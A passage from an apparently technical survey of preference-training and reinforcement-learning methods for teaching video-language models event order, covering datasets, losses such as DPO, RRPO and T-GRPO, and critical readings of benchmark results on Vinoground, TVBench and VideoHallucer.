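| Question, as printed | Chosen response, given the question with misleading text | Chosen response, given the plain question |

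The rejected videos have shuffled frames, cropped frames or blanks in place of some frames. For the questions, GPT-4o uses the correct answer and a caption of the video to write text that sounds plausible but contradicts the video. In the omelette example, the prompt could claim that the cook pours the egg before whisking it, then ask which she does first.

Liang and colleagues call the altered prompts "rejected questions", but their formula puts them on the chosen side, which makes more sense. A response about order should become less likely when the order in the video changes, because the video is the evidence for it. A false statement in the prompt isn't evidence, so the correct answer should stay the same. Putting the misleading prompt on the rejected side would train the model to abandon the correct answer when a prompt contradicts it.

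The printed version also has a drawback, because it can widen its margin by making the correct answer less likely for the plain question. The response comparison works against this by raising the correct answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, but it doesn't hold the correct answer's absolute probability constant. In the ablation, removing the video term mainly weakened resistance to the first shortcut, and removing the question term mainly weakened resistance to the second.

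The underlying data is the preference set that Zhang and colleagues made for LLaVA-Hound. They didn't design it around temporal order, so some of the shuffled videos are probably false rejections. PanoDPO also has no counterpart to PaMi-VDPO's weights.

### Preferences for videos, events and objects

*VistaDPO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses rejected videos using content marked by hand. Its dataset has 7,200 question-answer pairs on 3,878 videos from 14 existing datasets. For each video, two annotators independently marked the relevant times and key frames and drew boxes around the objects. The team discarded samples on which the two annotators disagreed.

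Suppose the question is "What does the cook whisk the egg with?" and the answer is "a fork". The table shows how each comparison could apply to this example and the weight of its loss in the total loss.

| Level | Chosen | Rejected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | "A fork" | "A spatula" and "a surfboard" | 1 |
| Video | The omelette video | An unrelated video from the same training batch | 1 |
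| Event | The whisking clip | The folding clip | 0.4 |
| Object | A frame of the whisking | The same frame with the fork masked | 0.2 |

The response level uses two rejected answers: one related to the video, with a weight of 0.7, and one unrelated to it, with a weight of 0.3. A further term, with a weight of 0.1, compares how far the model has moved from its reference at each word of the chosen and rejected answers.

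The printed video-level formula pairs the rejected video with the rejected response, although the accompanying text mentions only the chosen response. If the code follows the formula, the chosen and rejected pairs differ in both video and response, so the model can again lower the loss using wording alone.

None of the default rejected videos changes the order of events. The event comparison trains the model to find the right moment, much as TPO does. Ordering errors appear only in the rejected responses, and only 200 of the 7,200 pairs concern sequence. The 44% of the dataset labelled "temporal" is mostly about actions and changing relations between objects.

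Huang and colleagues report large reductions in hallucination. Video-LLaVA's overall score on VideoHallucer rose from 17.8 to 54.3, and PLLaVA's from 38.1 to 57.8. Both are older 7-billion-parameter models, and Video-LLaVA had much more room to improve than LLaVA-OneVision. Video-LLaVA's accuracy on basic questions also rose, from 95.1 to 98.2, so the gain can't be explained by the model answering "no" more often. Their ablation, rearranged here to add one component at a time, shows which components produced the gain.

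| Training of Video-LLaVA | VideoHallucer overall |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Ordinary DPO on LLaVA-Hound pairs | 29.5 |
| Ordinary DPO on VistaDPO pairs | 38.1 |
| With two rejected responses | 39.8 |
| With the video comparison as well | 46.6 |
| With the event comparison as well | 49.4 |
| With the object and word-level terms as well | 54.3 |

Ordinary DPO on the new dataset produced 20.3 points of the 36.5-point improvement, so better text pairs account for more than half of it. The video comparison added 6.8 points and the event comparison added 2.8. Removing only the event comparison from the full method lowered the score by 1.3.

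On MVBench, a broader test of temporal understanding, Video-LLaVA gained an average of 3.3 points and PLLaVA gained 2.7. Both models gained only 1.5 points on its action-sequence questions. Scores improved much more on four general question-answering benchmarks, but three of them share source datasets with the training data.

Another experiment gives somewhat better evidence about order. Huang and colleagues reversed the videos in the temporal part of VideoHallucer and changed the answers to match. VistaDPO lost less accuracy than Video-LLaVA, whether or not Video-LLaVA had been given LLaVA-Hound's DPO training. Since the default method includes no reversed videos, the model can't have learned to recognise reversal from its rejected inputs.

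They also tested other ways of making the rejected video, and report 67.2% accuracy for reversal against 54.3% for an unrelated video. This 13-point difference is not reliable evidence for reversal, because the two numbers are identical to the full method's scores on two different benchmarks, EventHallusion and VideoHallucer. The chart behind the comparison covers both benchmarks, so the comparison may be between a score on one and a score on the other.

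### Generating the rejected video

Annotation on this scale is expensive, and a rejected clip from real footage usually differs from the chosen one in many ways. *No Place to Hide* (2026), a hallucination benchmark, says good video pairs are expensive because storylines are fixed and many of the changes are unrelated to the target. It instead generates videos that keep the background and alter only the target detail or order, though it uses them mainly for testing.

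*CounterVid* (2026) trains on generated counterfactual clips that keep the scene but change the action, and it combines preferences between responses with preferences between videos. For the omelette, the rejected clip could show the same cook at the same counter stirring the egg in the pan instead of whisking it in a bowl. But if only the rejected clip is synthetic, the model can distinguish the two clips by the look of the footage.

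For questions about order, *CounterVid* joins short action clips in a controlled sequence. Joining a whisking clip and a pouring clip in both orders gives two videos with the same frames and one cut each, so neither looks more edited than the other. Each video is correct for its own description, so a developer can use either one as the chosen input and the other as the rejected input.

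## Training on the pairs: loss, order and schedule

Most of these methods train with DPO, but several change the loss or the training schedule. One reason is that a temporal error may affect only a word or two of a long answer.

### Long answers that differ in a few words

Suppose the chosen answer is "the cook heats the pan after whisking the egg, then pours it in and folds the omelette", and the rejected one says "before" instead of "after". DPO scores every word of both answers. The words before the difference cancel exactly, but the words after it don't, because the text preceding them differs. DPO therefore lowers the probability of "then pours it in and folds the omelette" in the rejected answer, although that part is true. It also raises the probability of the same words in the chosen answer, which offsets much of the effect. When the two answers differ in wording throughout, as in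 TPO, little of the effect is offset, and training penalises the true statements in the rejected answer along with the false one.

Sarkar and Etemad argue that long answers also produce large gradients, which can move the model far from its starting point and make it lose abilities it already had. They assume that the gradient of any single token's log-probability is at most $M$ in size. DPO's gradient is then at most $\beta M$ times the total number of tokens in both answers. If the loss scores only the differing tokens, the limit is $\beta M$ times the number of those tokens. For two 60-token answers that differ in three tokens each, the limits are $120\beta M$ and $6\beta M$.

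These are upper limits, so they don't show how large the gradients are in practice. The limit for DPO also ignores that shared words cancel, an effect that is greatest when the two answers match closely, as they do in RRPO's data. How far a trained model has moved from its reference is better evidence.

### TPO's added SFT term

DPO can make both answers less likely, which mDPO discourages with its anchor. TPO instead adds an SFT loss on the chosen response:

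$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid V,x)\big]
$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the SFT term. Li and colleagues used $\beta=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.5$ for LongVA, and $\beta=0.2$ and $\alpha=1$ for LLaVA-Video.

With these settings, the SFT term may be stronger than the DPO term. At the start of training, DPO pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with a weight of $\beta/2$, which is 0.15 for LongVA and 0.1 for LLaVA-Video. The SFT term's weight is $\alpha$, which is about three times as large for LongVA and ten times as large for LLaVA-Video. These ratios hold if the code sums the log-probabilities over all tokens, as the printed formula does. If it averages them, as SFT code often does, the SFT weight for a 60-token answer on LongVA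 is only 0.008. Anyone who reuses these values should check which version the code implements.

Li and colleagues also trained LongVA with SFT on the chosen responses alone. This raised its average over three benchmarks by 0.9 points, compared with 2.8 for TPO, so SFT on good answers explains about a third of the gain. The comparison shows that adding the preference loss helps, but not whether DPO needed the SFT term. When the model writes its own chosen responses, the SFT term also reinforces any mistakes they contain.

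### RRPO: scoring only the differing words

RRPO applies the preference loss only to the phrases that differ, and uses a second term to keep the rest of the model's behaviour stable. For an answer pair with $N$ differing phrases, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma(u)+\alpha\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid V,x,y_{w,<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid V,x,y_{w,<t})\big)\Big],\qquad u=\beta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\rho(y_w^{i})-\rho(y_l^{i})\big]
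$$

Here $y_w^i$ and $y_l^i$ are the $i$-th differing phrase in the chosen and rejected answers, and $\rho$ is the same log-ratio as in DPO, calculated for that phrase given the words before it. The second term runs through the chosen answer token by token. At each position $t$, it compares the trained model's probabilities for every possible next token with the reference model's. (The printed formula gives this term the opposite sign, which would reward divergence, but the pseudocode treats it as a penalty.)

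Of the words in the pan example, only "after" and "before" affect $u$ and the first term. If their log-ratios are +1 and −2 and $\beta=0.1$, then $u=0.3$ and the first term is 0.55.

Sarkar and Etemad point out that when the loss scores so few words, a model could learn to produce the right key words in short or incomplete answers. The KL term discourages this by keeping the model's predictions close to the reference model's throughout the chosen answer. TPO's SFT term also acts on the chosen answer, but it raises that answer's probability.

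RRPO requires a correct phrase for every incorrect one, so it doesn't naturally handle omissions. If the rejected answer leaves out the pouring, the loss has no wrong phrase to penalise. It therefore suits swapped events better than the shorter captions that TEMPLE gets by dropping clips.

Sarkar and Etemad compared RRPO with DPO and three variants on LongVU, and tested RRPO with each part removed in turn. DDPO gives extra weight to the words that differ between the two responses. TDPO adds a token-by-token KL term to DPO. DPA combines phrase-level scoring with a KL term, but compares the phrases' probabilities directly instead of their ratios to the reference model. The table shows how many points each method added to LongVU's original scores.

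| Training of LongVU | TVBench | VideoHallucer | Video-MME | MLVU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.6 | +1.7 | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| DPA | +0.9 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| TDPO | +0.2 | +2.2 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| DDPO | +0.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| RRPO without the KL term | +1.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| RRPO without phrase scoring | +0.6 | +3.8 | +1.6 | +0.9 | +1.7 |
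| RRPO | +2.8 | +4.8 | +1.5 | +0.9 | +2.5 |

Phrase scoring without the KL term did no better than DPO. The KL term without phrase scoring produced about two thirds of RRPO's gain. Adding phrase scoring to the KL term raised the TVBench score by 2.2 points and the VideoHallucer score by 1.0, but left scores on the two general benchmarks almost unchanged. This suggests that phrase scoring helps with questions about time in particular, though the results come from only one model.

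After training, the model's KL divergence from its reference was about 1 with RRPO and 20 with DPO. Some of this difference arises because RRPO's loss directly penalises a divergence of this kind. Low divergence alone doesn't explain RRPO's better scores, since TDPO and DPA diverged about as little and gained much less. Sarkar and Etemad also trained RRPO at a higher learning rate than DPO, citing RRPO's smaller gradients, so some of the gain may come from the learning rate rather than the loss.

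### TEMPLE's schedule from easy to hard pairs

TEMPLE keeps the ordinary DPO loss but changes the order in which the model trains on the pairs. Li and colleagues train in four stages, starting with the pairs they consider easiest (*r* = 16) and continuing with *r* = 8, 4 and 2. Each stage uses only the 6,385 pairs from one level and takes about an hour on eight H800 GPUs. The image encoder stays frozen, and LoRA trains only small matrices added to the language model.

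The model's Vinoground score rose steadily from stage to stage, which the paper presents as support for the schedule. But each stage also adds training data, so some or all of the rise could come from the additional pairs. By the end, the model has trained on 25,540 pairs, while the single-level models in the same comparison trained on 6,385 each. Training on all 25,540 pairs in random order would distinguish the effect of the schedule from that of the extra data.

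The doubt about the formula for *r* also affects the schedule. If the code follows the formula as printed, training moves from pairs about missing events to pairs about order. This progression is reasonable, but it is not the same as moving from large changes to small ones.

### Preference training before SFT

Developers usually apply DPO after SFT, when the model can already follow instructions. TPO and RRPO start from models that have finished SFT. TEMPLE applies DPO before SFT. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a weak connection between video and text will learn shortcuts during SFT, so it should first learn to match descriptions to events. After DPO, they run SFT on 60,000 random examples from LLaVA-Video-178K, with the image encoder unfrozen and a learning rate 20 times higher.

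In a comparison of several training orders on Qwen2-VL-7B, DPO followed by SFT scored highest on Video-MME, MLVU and Vinoground, although the differences appear only in a chart. SFT after DPO also had a lower loss and steadier gradients than SFT alone.

The lower loss is weak evidence of better temporal understanding, because the preference pairs and the SFT examples come from the same video dataset. Training on captions of such videos would probably lower the loss on the SFT examples anyway. The task the model trained on last could also explain the final scores. TEMPLE's pairs contain only long captions, so a model that finishes with DPO goes straight from writing captions to answering benchmark questions, while one that finishes with SFT trains on questions again first. If that is the reason, the order should matter less for RRPO and TimeWarp, whose pairs include questions.

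"Before SFT" here means before an additional round of SFT. Qwen2-VL could already follow instructions, since it wrote the clip captions and merged them into the preference pairs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that preference training works on a model with no instruction training.

### Pairs from another model

Li and colleagues tested whether pairs from one model help another, both between the two sizes of Qwen2-VL discussed earlier and between model families. The table gives the results for each model before training, after SFT alone, and after DPO and SFT. Each Vinoground item has two videos and two captions. The text score counts an item only if the model picks the right caption for both videos, and the video score counts it only if the model picks the right video for both captions. Random guessing would score 25% on each.

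| Model and training | Video-MME | MLVU | Vinoground text | Vinoground video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B** | 63.1 | 64.0 | 41.6 | 34.6 |
| SFT | 63.1 | 65.5 | 42.8 | 28.8 |
| Pairs from Qwen2-VL-7B, then SFT | 63.8 | 67.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 |
| **InternVL2.5-8B** | 64.4 | 67.8 | 42.6 | 23.8 |
| SFT | 64.7 | 67.4 | 42.8 | 24.4 |
| Pairs from Qwen2-VL-7B, then SFT | 64.3 | 67.9 | 45.0 | 24.4 |
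| **Qwen2-VL-7B** | 60.4 | 64.5 | 34.0 | 26.6 |
| SFT | 60.7 | 64.6 | 34.6 | 26.6 |
| Its own pairs, then SFT | 61.0 | 65.8 | 37.2 | 29.6 |
| Pairs from Qwen2-VL-2B, then SFT | 60.9 | 64.3 | 37.4 | 28.2 |
| **Qwen2-VL-2B** | 55.2 | 57.7 | 26.4 | 24.6 |
| SFT | 54.6 | 60.0 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| Its own pairs, then SFT | 55.1 | 60.2 | 28.0 | 25.2 |
| Pairs from Qwen2-VL-7B, then SFT | 52.9 | 59.5 | 26.0 | 24.6 |

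Qwen2.5-VL's video score on Vinoground falls from 34.6 to 25.8, which is roughly what guessing would give. SFT alone accounts for 5.8 points of the fall, and adding the TEMPLE pairs accounts for the other 3.0. Vinoground has 500 pairs of videos, so each score has a standard error of about two points. The total fall is too large to dismiss as noise, but the 3.0 points from the TEMPLE pairs could be noise.

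The text score improved over SFT alone for all three larger models, by 1.4 to 2.8 points. TEMPLE trains much the same skill, since each of its pairs has one video and two descriptions to choose between. The video score requires choosing between two videos, and no TEMPLE pair contains a second video. This may be why improvements from another model's pairs didn't carry over reliably to that score.

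Li and colleagues conclude that pairs work best when they match the abilities of the model being trained. The results for Qwen2-VL-2B fit that conclusion, but its Vinoground scores are weak evidence about which pairs are better, because they stay close to 25% under every kind of training. Its Video-MME scores are better evidence, at 55.1 when it trains on its own pairs and 52.9 when it trains on others.

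### A failed attempt with single answers

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs, which would make data easier to collect. Vani and colleagues tried it on LLaVA-Hound, using their TimeWarp data.

They split each pair into a good and a bad answer for the original video, then added the shuffled video with the same two answers and their labels reversed. This made four labelled answers from each pair, and they drew 15,000 at random from the pool.

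| Training of LLaVA-Hound | Vinoground text | Vinoground video | TempCompass multiple choice | TempCompass caption matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.1 | 26.5 | 56.5 | 60.1 |
| DPO on TimeWarp pairs | 22.2 | 31.6 | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| KTO | 24.1 | 26.6 | 53.5 | 55.9 |

The DPO row uses the scores from the paper's main results. The paper's own KTO comparison seems to combine scores from two DPO models, because its Vinoground figures match those of a model trained without TimeWarp data.

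KTO did not change the Vinoground scores and lowered both TempCompass scores by three to four points. The loss also failed to settle after 1,400 steps. Vani and colleagues suggest that the differences between good and bad answers were too subtle, as in the pair about a woman who either waves or looks down before discussing her skincare routine. KTO makes almost no update on an example that is too hard for the model, which avoids learning from noise but can also discard useful examples.

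This explanation fits the Vinoground results but not the fall on TempCompass. If KTO had simply ignored the hard examples, the scores should have stayed near the SFT baseline. False rejections may have contributed to the fall, because when shuffling doesn't change the answer, reversing the labels marks a correct answer as bad and an incorrect one as good. Random sampling also broke up most of the contrasts. With a quarter of the pool selected, the good and bad answers to the same video and question would both be kept only about one time in 16. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether KTO could work with carefully checked labels.

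### Perturbed video as a control in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates new answers throughout training, and a reward replaces the fixed chosen and rejected responses. The methods here build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, each answer gets a reward $R_i$, and GRPO calculates an advantage:

$$
A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}
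$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

In *Video-R1*, Feng, Gong and colleagues (2025) add shuffled video as a control and call the method T-GRPO. The model answers each question several times from the ordered frames and several times from shuffled ones. If the share of correct answers is at least as high with ordered frames as with shuffled ones, each correct answer from the ordered frames earns a bonus of 0.3. The team first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SFT on 165,000 worked solutions, then with T-GRPO on 116,000 video and about 146,000 image examples, applying the bonus only to the videos.

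A model can get the bonus without using frame order. Feng and colleagues describe the bonus as a reward for doing better on ordered frames than on shuffled ones, but their formula also gives it when the model does equally well on both. A model that always names the colour of the pan correctly would get the bonus, even though shuffling doesn't change its answers.

The bonus also cancels in the simplest case. Suppose the model gets four of eight answers right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The bonus raises the reward for a correct answer to 1.3 and both the mean and the standard deviation to 0.65, so the advantages stay the same.

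The temporal bonus has an effect only when answers differ in more than correctness. For example, Video-R1 adds 0.2 to the reward for correct answers of a preferred length. If two of the four correct answers receive this, the temporal bonus reduces their lead in advantage over the other two from 0.36 to 0.28. This slightly weakens the length reward, without favouring answers that rely on order. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would preserve the bonus and give more weight to questions on which ordered frames help, provided that ties no longer earn the bonus.

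Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, use reversed video instead. Their method, ArrowRL, has the model answer once from the reversed video, giving $\tilde{o}$, and several times from the forward one. Each forward answer $o_i$ gets the reward

$$
r_i=\mathrm{Sim}(o_i,o^{*})+\alpha_i\,\big[1-\mathrm{Sim}(o_i,\tilde{o})\big]
$$

where $o^{*}$ is the correct answer and Sim is a similarity from 0 to 1. For multiple-choice questions, Sim is 1 for an identical answer and 0 otherwise. For open answers, a language model scores it. The first part rewards correct answers, and the second rewards answers that differ from the one for the reversed video.

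In one example, a woman places cheese on a table, and the model describes the reversed video as "picking up" cheese. A forward answer that says "placing" gets a reverse reward of 0.8, while the vaguer "arranging" gets 0.6. This reward differs between answers to the same question, so unlike the T-GRPO bonus, it doesn't cancel out.

The reverse reward works well only if the model detects the reversal. In Rahman's tests, models often described reversed footage as if it ran forwards. When this happens, $\tilde{o}$ resembles the correct forward answer, so the second part of the reward penalises the correct answer. Videos that look the same in both directions cause a similar problem. Xue and colleagues respond by choosing training examples that depend strongly on time and by adjusting $\alpha_i$ during training.

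T-GRPO and ArrowRL use the perturbed video only to calculate the reward and don't train on the model's answers to it. This gives the model less opportunity to learn the signs of a perturbation than in VDPO, which uses the perturbed video as a training input.

*Reasoning as Intersection* (2026) gives correct answers a bonus under nearly the same rule as Video-R1, including its treatment of ties, and adds a reward for using frames that contain the evidence. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduces GRPO, T-GRPO and ArrowRL as baselines with the same model, data and shared settings. Besides the temporal bonus, its T-GRPO version rewards only correctness and format, so by the arithmetic above it should differ from plain GRPO only when some answers break the format.

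Rewarding correct answers does not by itself teach a model the order of events. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) compared GRPO with SFT on Qwen3-VL-8B, with three training runs of each, and tested the models on CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos of colliding objects. With ordered frames, GRPO was 3.9 points less accurate than SFT (97.5% interval: 0.5 to 7.4 points less). Shuffling the frames lowered accuracy by 2.8 points less with GRPO than with SFT, but the interval, from 6.6 points less to 0.9 points more, includes no difference. Post-training also improved scores when the models got no frames, so part of any gain can come from guessing or formatting. The paper proposes giving credit only when the answer depends on order, which requires examples whose correct answer changes when plausible events swap places.

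### Settings of the main recipes

The table lists the settings for the preference-training recipes. GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the training time. The $\beta$ values aren't directly comparable, because RRPO applies $\beta$ to a few phrases and the others apply it to whole answers. TimeWarp's total includes 17,000 preference pairs from LLaVA-Hound. A dash means the paper's main description of its training settings doesn't give the value.

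| Recipe and model | Pairs | Learning rate | $\beta$ | Frames in training | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO, LongVA-7B | 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 | – | About 32 (A100) |
| TPO, LLaVA-Video-7B | 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.2 | – | About 32 (A100) |
| RRPO, VideoChat2-7B | 25,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 | 16 | 4 to 40 (A100) |
| RRPO, LLaVA-Video-7B | 21,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 16 or 32 | 4 to 40 (A100) |
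| RRPO, LongVU-7B | 22,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 16 | 4 to 40 (A100) |
| TEMPLE, Qwen2-VL | 25,540 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | – | 2 a second, up to 100 | About 32 (H800), plus 24 for SFT |
| TimeWarp, LLaVA-Hound | 32,000 | Up to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | – | 10 | About 60 (A100), all experiments |
| TimeWarp, Video-LLaMA3 | 32,000 | Up to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | – | 10 | About 25 (A100), all experiments |

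## What trained models gained on benchmarks

Models trained on perturbed video gain the most on hallucination tests, by 5 to 10 points in the best cases. On benchmarks about time, most gains are three points or less, and some scores fall. Most of these benchmarks mix questions about order with questions about content, so a higher score does not always mean that a model orders events better.

### What the benchmarks measure

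| Benchmark | Task | How far it needs order |
|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | Questions on videos from 11 seconds to an hour long | Little, apart from small temporal categories |
| MLVU | Several kinds of task on long videos | Limited, since one average covers all the tasks |
| TVBench | Multiple-choice questions on movement, scene changes and when actions happen | Strongly, for most tasks |
| TempCompass | Questions and captions on five aspects of time | One aspect is event order |
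| VideoHallucer | Paired questions, one about something false or absent | Little, since most parts concern content |
| VidHalluc | Questions on actions and scene changes, and ranking scenes | Mainly in the ranking task |
| EventHallusion | Questions on unusual or misleading events | Little, since it mostly tests which events occur |
| Vinoground | Matching two videos to two captions | Almost entirely |

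TVBench was created because models could pass earlier benchmarks without following events over time. In *Lost in Time* (2024), which introduced TVBench, text-only and image models scored close to chance, and strong video models lost accuracy on shuffled or reversed videos. Guessing gives 31.5% on average, according to Rahman, because the tasks have two to four options each. Rahman also found that reversing the frames lowered the accuracy of Qwen models on every temporal task in TVBench but hardly affected the non-temporal ones, so the overall score includes some questions that don't depend on order.

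The five aspects in *TempCompass* (2024) are action, speed, direction, attribute change and event order. The action and speed questions don't test which event came first, so a model can improve on TempCompass without getting better at event order.

TVBench and TempCompass can also rank models differently. Sarkar and Etemad report that GPT-4o scores 39.9 on TVBench and 73.8 on TempCompass, while the much smaller LongVU scores 53.7 and 63.9. They warn that the figures for outside models may not be directly comparable, but such large gaps in opposite directions suggest that the two benchmarks test different abilities.

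### Vinoground's three scores

*Vinoground* (Zhang, Cai and Lee, 2024) comes closest of these benchmarks to testing the order of events directly. It contains 500 pairs of short videos whose captions use the same words in a different order, such as a man who eats before watching television and one who watches television before eating. Both videos in a pair are natural footage, so a model can't identify the wrong one from signs of editing. Zhang, Cai and Lee criticise TempCompass on this point, because its event-order videos either join two unrelated clips or run backwards.

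The text score tests whether the model picks the right caption for each video, and the video score tests whether it picks the right video for each caption. Each score counts a pair only if both choices are right. For the video score, the two videos play one after the other with two seconds of black between them, and the model picks the segment that fits the caption. The group score counts a pair only if all four choices are right. People score about 90%, and GPT-4o scored about 50% on text and video in 2024.

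Guessing gives 25% on the text and video scores. For the group score, the original paper gives 16.67%, which is right for models that rate how well each caption fits each video. Both correct combinations then have to outrank both wrong ones, which happens in one of six random rankings. A video-language model instead answers four separate questions with two options each, so guessing gets all four right 6.25% of the time. TimeWarp, by Vani and colleagues, gives 12.5% for the group score, which matches neither case.

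A model can also score below chance. If the options stay in the same order and the model always answers "A", it gets only one question in each pair right and scores zero. In the test that Vani and colleagues ran on their own training data, no model got more than 3.2% of the groups right. LLaVA-Hound's video score was 3.9%, against 25% for guessing. A score that low suggests the model kept choosing the same position, so it is poor evidence that the data is difficult in a useful way.

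### How large a difference has to be

The main results for TPO, RRPO, TEMPLE and TimeWarp are single scores without error bars, so small differences could be chance. Suppose training changes whether 10% of a model's answers are correct, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. In 95% of cases, the score would then move by no more than about 1.2 points on TVBench (2,525 questions), 0.7 on TempCompass (7,540 questions) and 2.8 on Vinoground (500 pairs). Retraining with a different random seed would add further variation.

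The test set-up can change a score more than the training does. LLaVA-Video scores 45.6 on TVBench in published results, but in Sarkar and Etemad's tests it scored 49.6 with 32 frames, 51.0 with 64 and 49.4 with 128. On Vinoground, Qwen2.5-VL's text, video and group scores are 41.6, 34.6 and 17.6 in the TEMPLE paper but 36.2, 27.6 and 11.4 in the TimeWarp paper. TEMPLE's tests allow up to 64 frames and TimeWarp's use 10, which may explain much of the gap. Only comparisons within one paper, with the same settings, are reliable enough to show an effect of one or two points.

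### TPO and the value of its rejected answers

Li and colleagues at Stanford trained LongVA-7B with TPO on 10,000 pairs and compared TPO with several other kinds of training on three general benchmarks.

| Training of LongVA-7B | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 58.8 | 52.6 |
| SFT on TPO's chosen answers | 52.7 | 58.9 | 53.9 |
| SFT on answers by GPT-4o-mini | 53.1 | 59.9 | 54.2 |
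| DPO on LLaVA-Hound's pairs | 52.8 | 59.1 | 53.6 |
| LLaVA-Hound's method on TPO's videos | 52.6 | 59.3 | 53.7 |
| TPO | 54.2 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

With the same chosen answers, TPO scored 1.5 points higher than SFT on LongVideoBench (another test of long videos), 2.8 higher on MLVU and 1.2 higher on Video-MME. The rejected answers account for this difference, which is nearly all of TPO's gain on MLVU. LLaVA-Hound's method, which uses ChatGPT's ratings to choose the pairs, gained about one point on average from the same videos and amount of data. This supports the claim that hiding frames produces more useful rejected answers than relying on the model's ordinary mistakes, although TPO's filtering of pairs and added SFT term may also contribute.

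Compared with SFT on the chosen answers, TPO scored 2.4 points higher on Video-MME's medium-length videos, but only 0.5 higher on short ones and 0.6 on long ones. With subtitles, its overall advantage fell from 1.2 points to 0.7. None of the three benchmarks tests temporal order separately, so these results fit the skill that TPO's pairs mostly train, finding the part of a video that contains the answer.

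Li and colleagues compared LLaVA-Video-7B trained with TPO against published scores for the untrained model. By that comparison, TPO raised the model's scores from 58.2 to 60.1 on LongVideoBench, from 70.8 to 71.1 on MLVU and from 63.3 to 65.6 on Video-MME. Sarkar and Etemad later tested both models themselves.

| Benchmark | Untrained LLaVA-Video | LLaVA-Video with TPO |
|---|---|---|
| TVBench | 51.0 | 51.1 |
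| TempCompass | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| VideoHallucer | 50.0 | 50.6 |
| VidHalluc | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| MLVU | 68.6 | 68.7 |
| LongVideoBench | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| Video-MME | 64.0 | 65.6 |

Only Video-MME shows a clear difference, and even that is doubtful. The TPO model's scores on Video-MME and LongVideoBench are identical to those in the TPO paper, so Sarkar and Etemad may have copied them instead of measuring them again. If so, the 1.6-point gain on Video-MME comes from comparing results from two different set-ups.

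Sarkar and Etemad have a competing method, but the two temporal results make it unlikely that the re-test missed an effect. One likely reason for the lack of effect is that the training barely changed LLaVA-Video, which Li and colleagues trained at less than a tenth of the learning rate they used for LongVA. The re-test doesn't cover LongVA, where TPO had larger gains and was properly compared with SFT.

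### RRPO on three base models

Sarkar and Etemad report the widest set of results, covering three 7-billion-parameter models and eight benchmarks. They trained each model on 21,000 to 25,000 pairs. The table shows how much each model's scores changed after training with 16 frames. The last column averages MVBench (short videos), Video-MME, MLVU and LongVideoBench.

| Model and training | TVBench | TempCompass | VideoHallucer | VidHalluc | General |
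|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat2, DPO | +1.7 | +0.7 | −1.0 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| VideoChat2, RRPO | +1.8 | +0.9 | +9.8 | +3.1 | +1.5 |
| LLaVA-Video, DPO | +0.9 | +0.4 | +3.3 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| LLaVA-Video, RRPO | +0.9 | +0.8 | +5.7 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| LongVU, DPO | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1.7 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| LongVU, RRPO | +2.8 | +0.6 | +4.8 | +4.4 | +1.2 |

RRPO raised scores on VideoHallucer by 4.8 to 9.8 points but on TempCompass by less than one. On TVBench, the gain is convincing for LongVU and probably real for VideoChat2, but chance could account for LLaVA-Video's 0.9 points. Still, all six changes on TVBench and all six on TempCompass are positive, so the preference pairs probably had some effect on temporal questions.

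RRPO clearly outperformed ordinary DPO on the temporal benchmarks only with LongVU. With VideoChat2 and LLaVA-Video, DPO did almost as well on those benchmarks, and RRPO's advantage was mostly in reducing hallucination and preserving general ability. DPO lowered LLaVA-Video's score on all four general benchmarks, by 0.5 to 1.2 points, while RRPO raised all four.

The largest gain in the table is VideoChat2's on VideoHallucer, where RRPO raised its score from 23.1 to 32.9. The starting score was slightly below the 25% that guessing would give on two yes-or-no questions, so much of the improvement may come from the model no longer answering "yes" to everything. LLaVA-Video's rise from 50.0 to 55.7 is smaller but is better evidence of the effect on a competent model. The gap between hallucination and temporal scores resembles PaMi-VDPO's, which led on VideoHallucer but scored almost the same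 as SFT on TempCompass.

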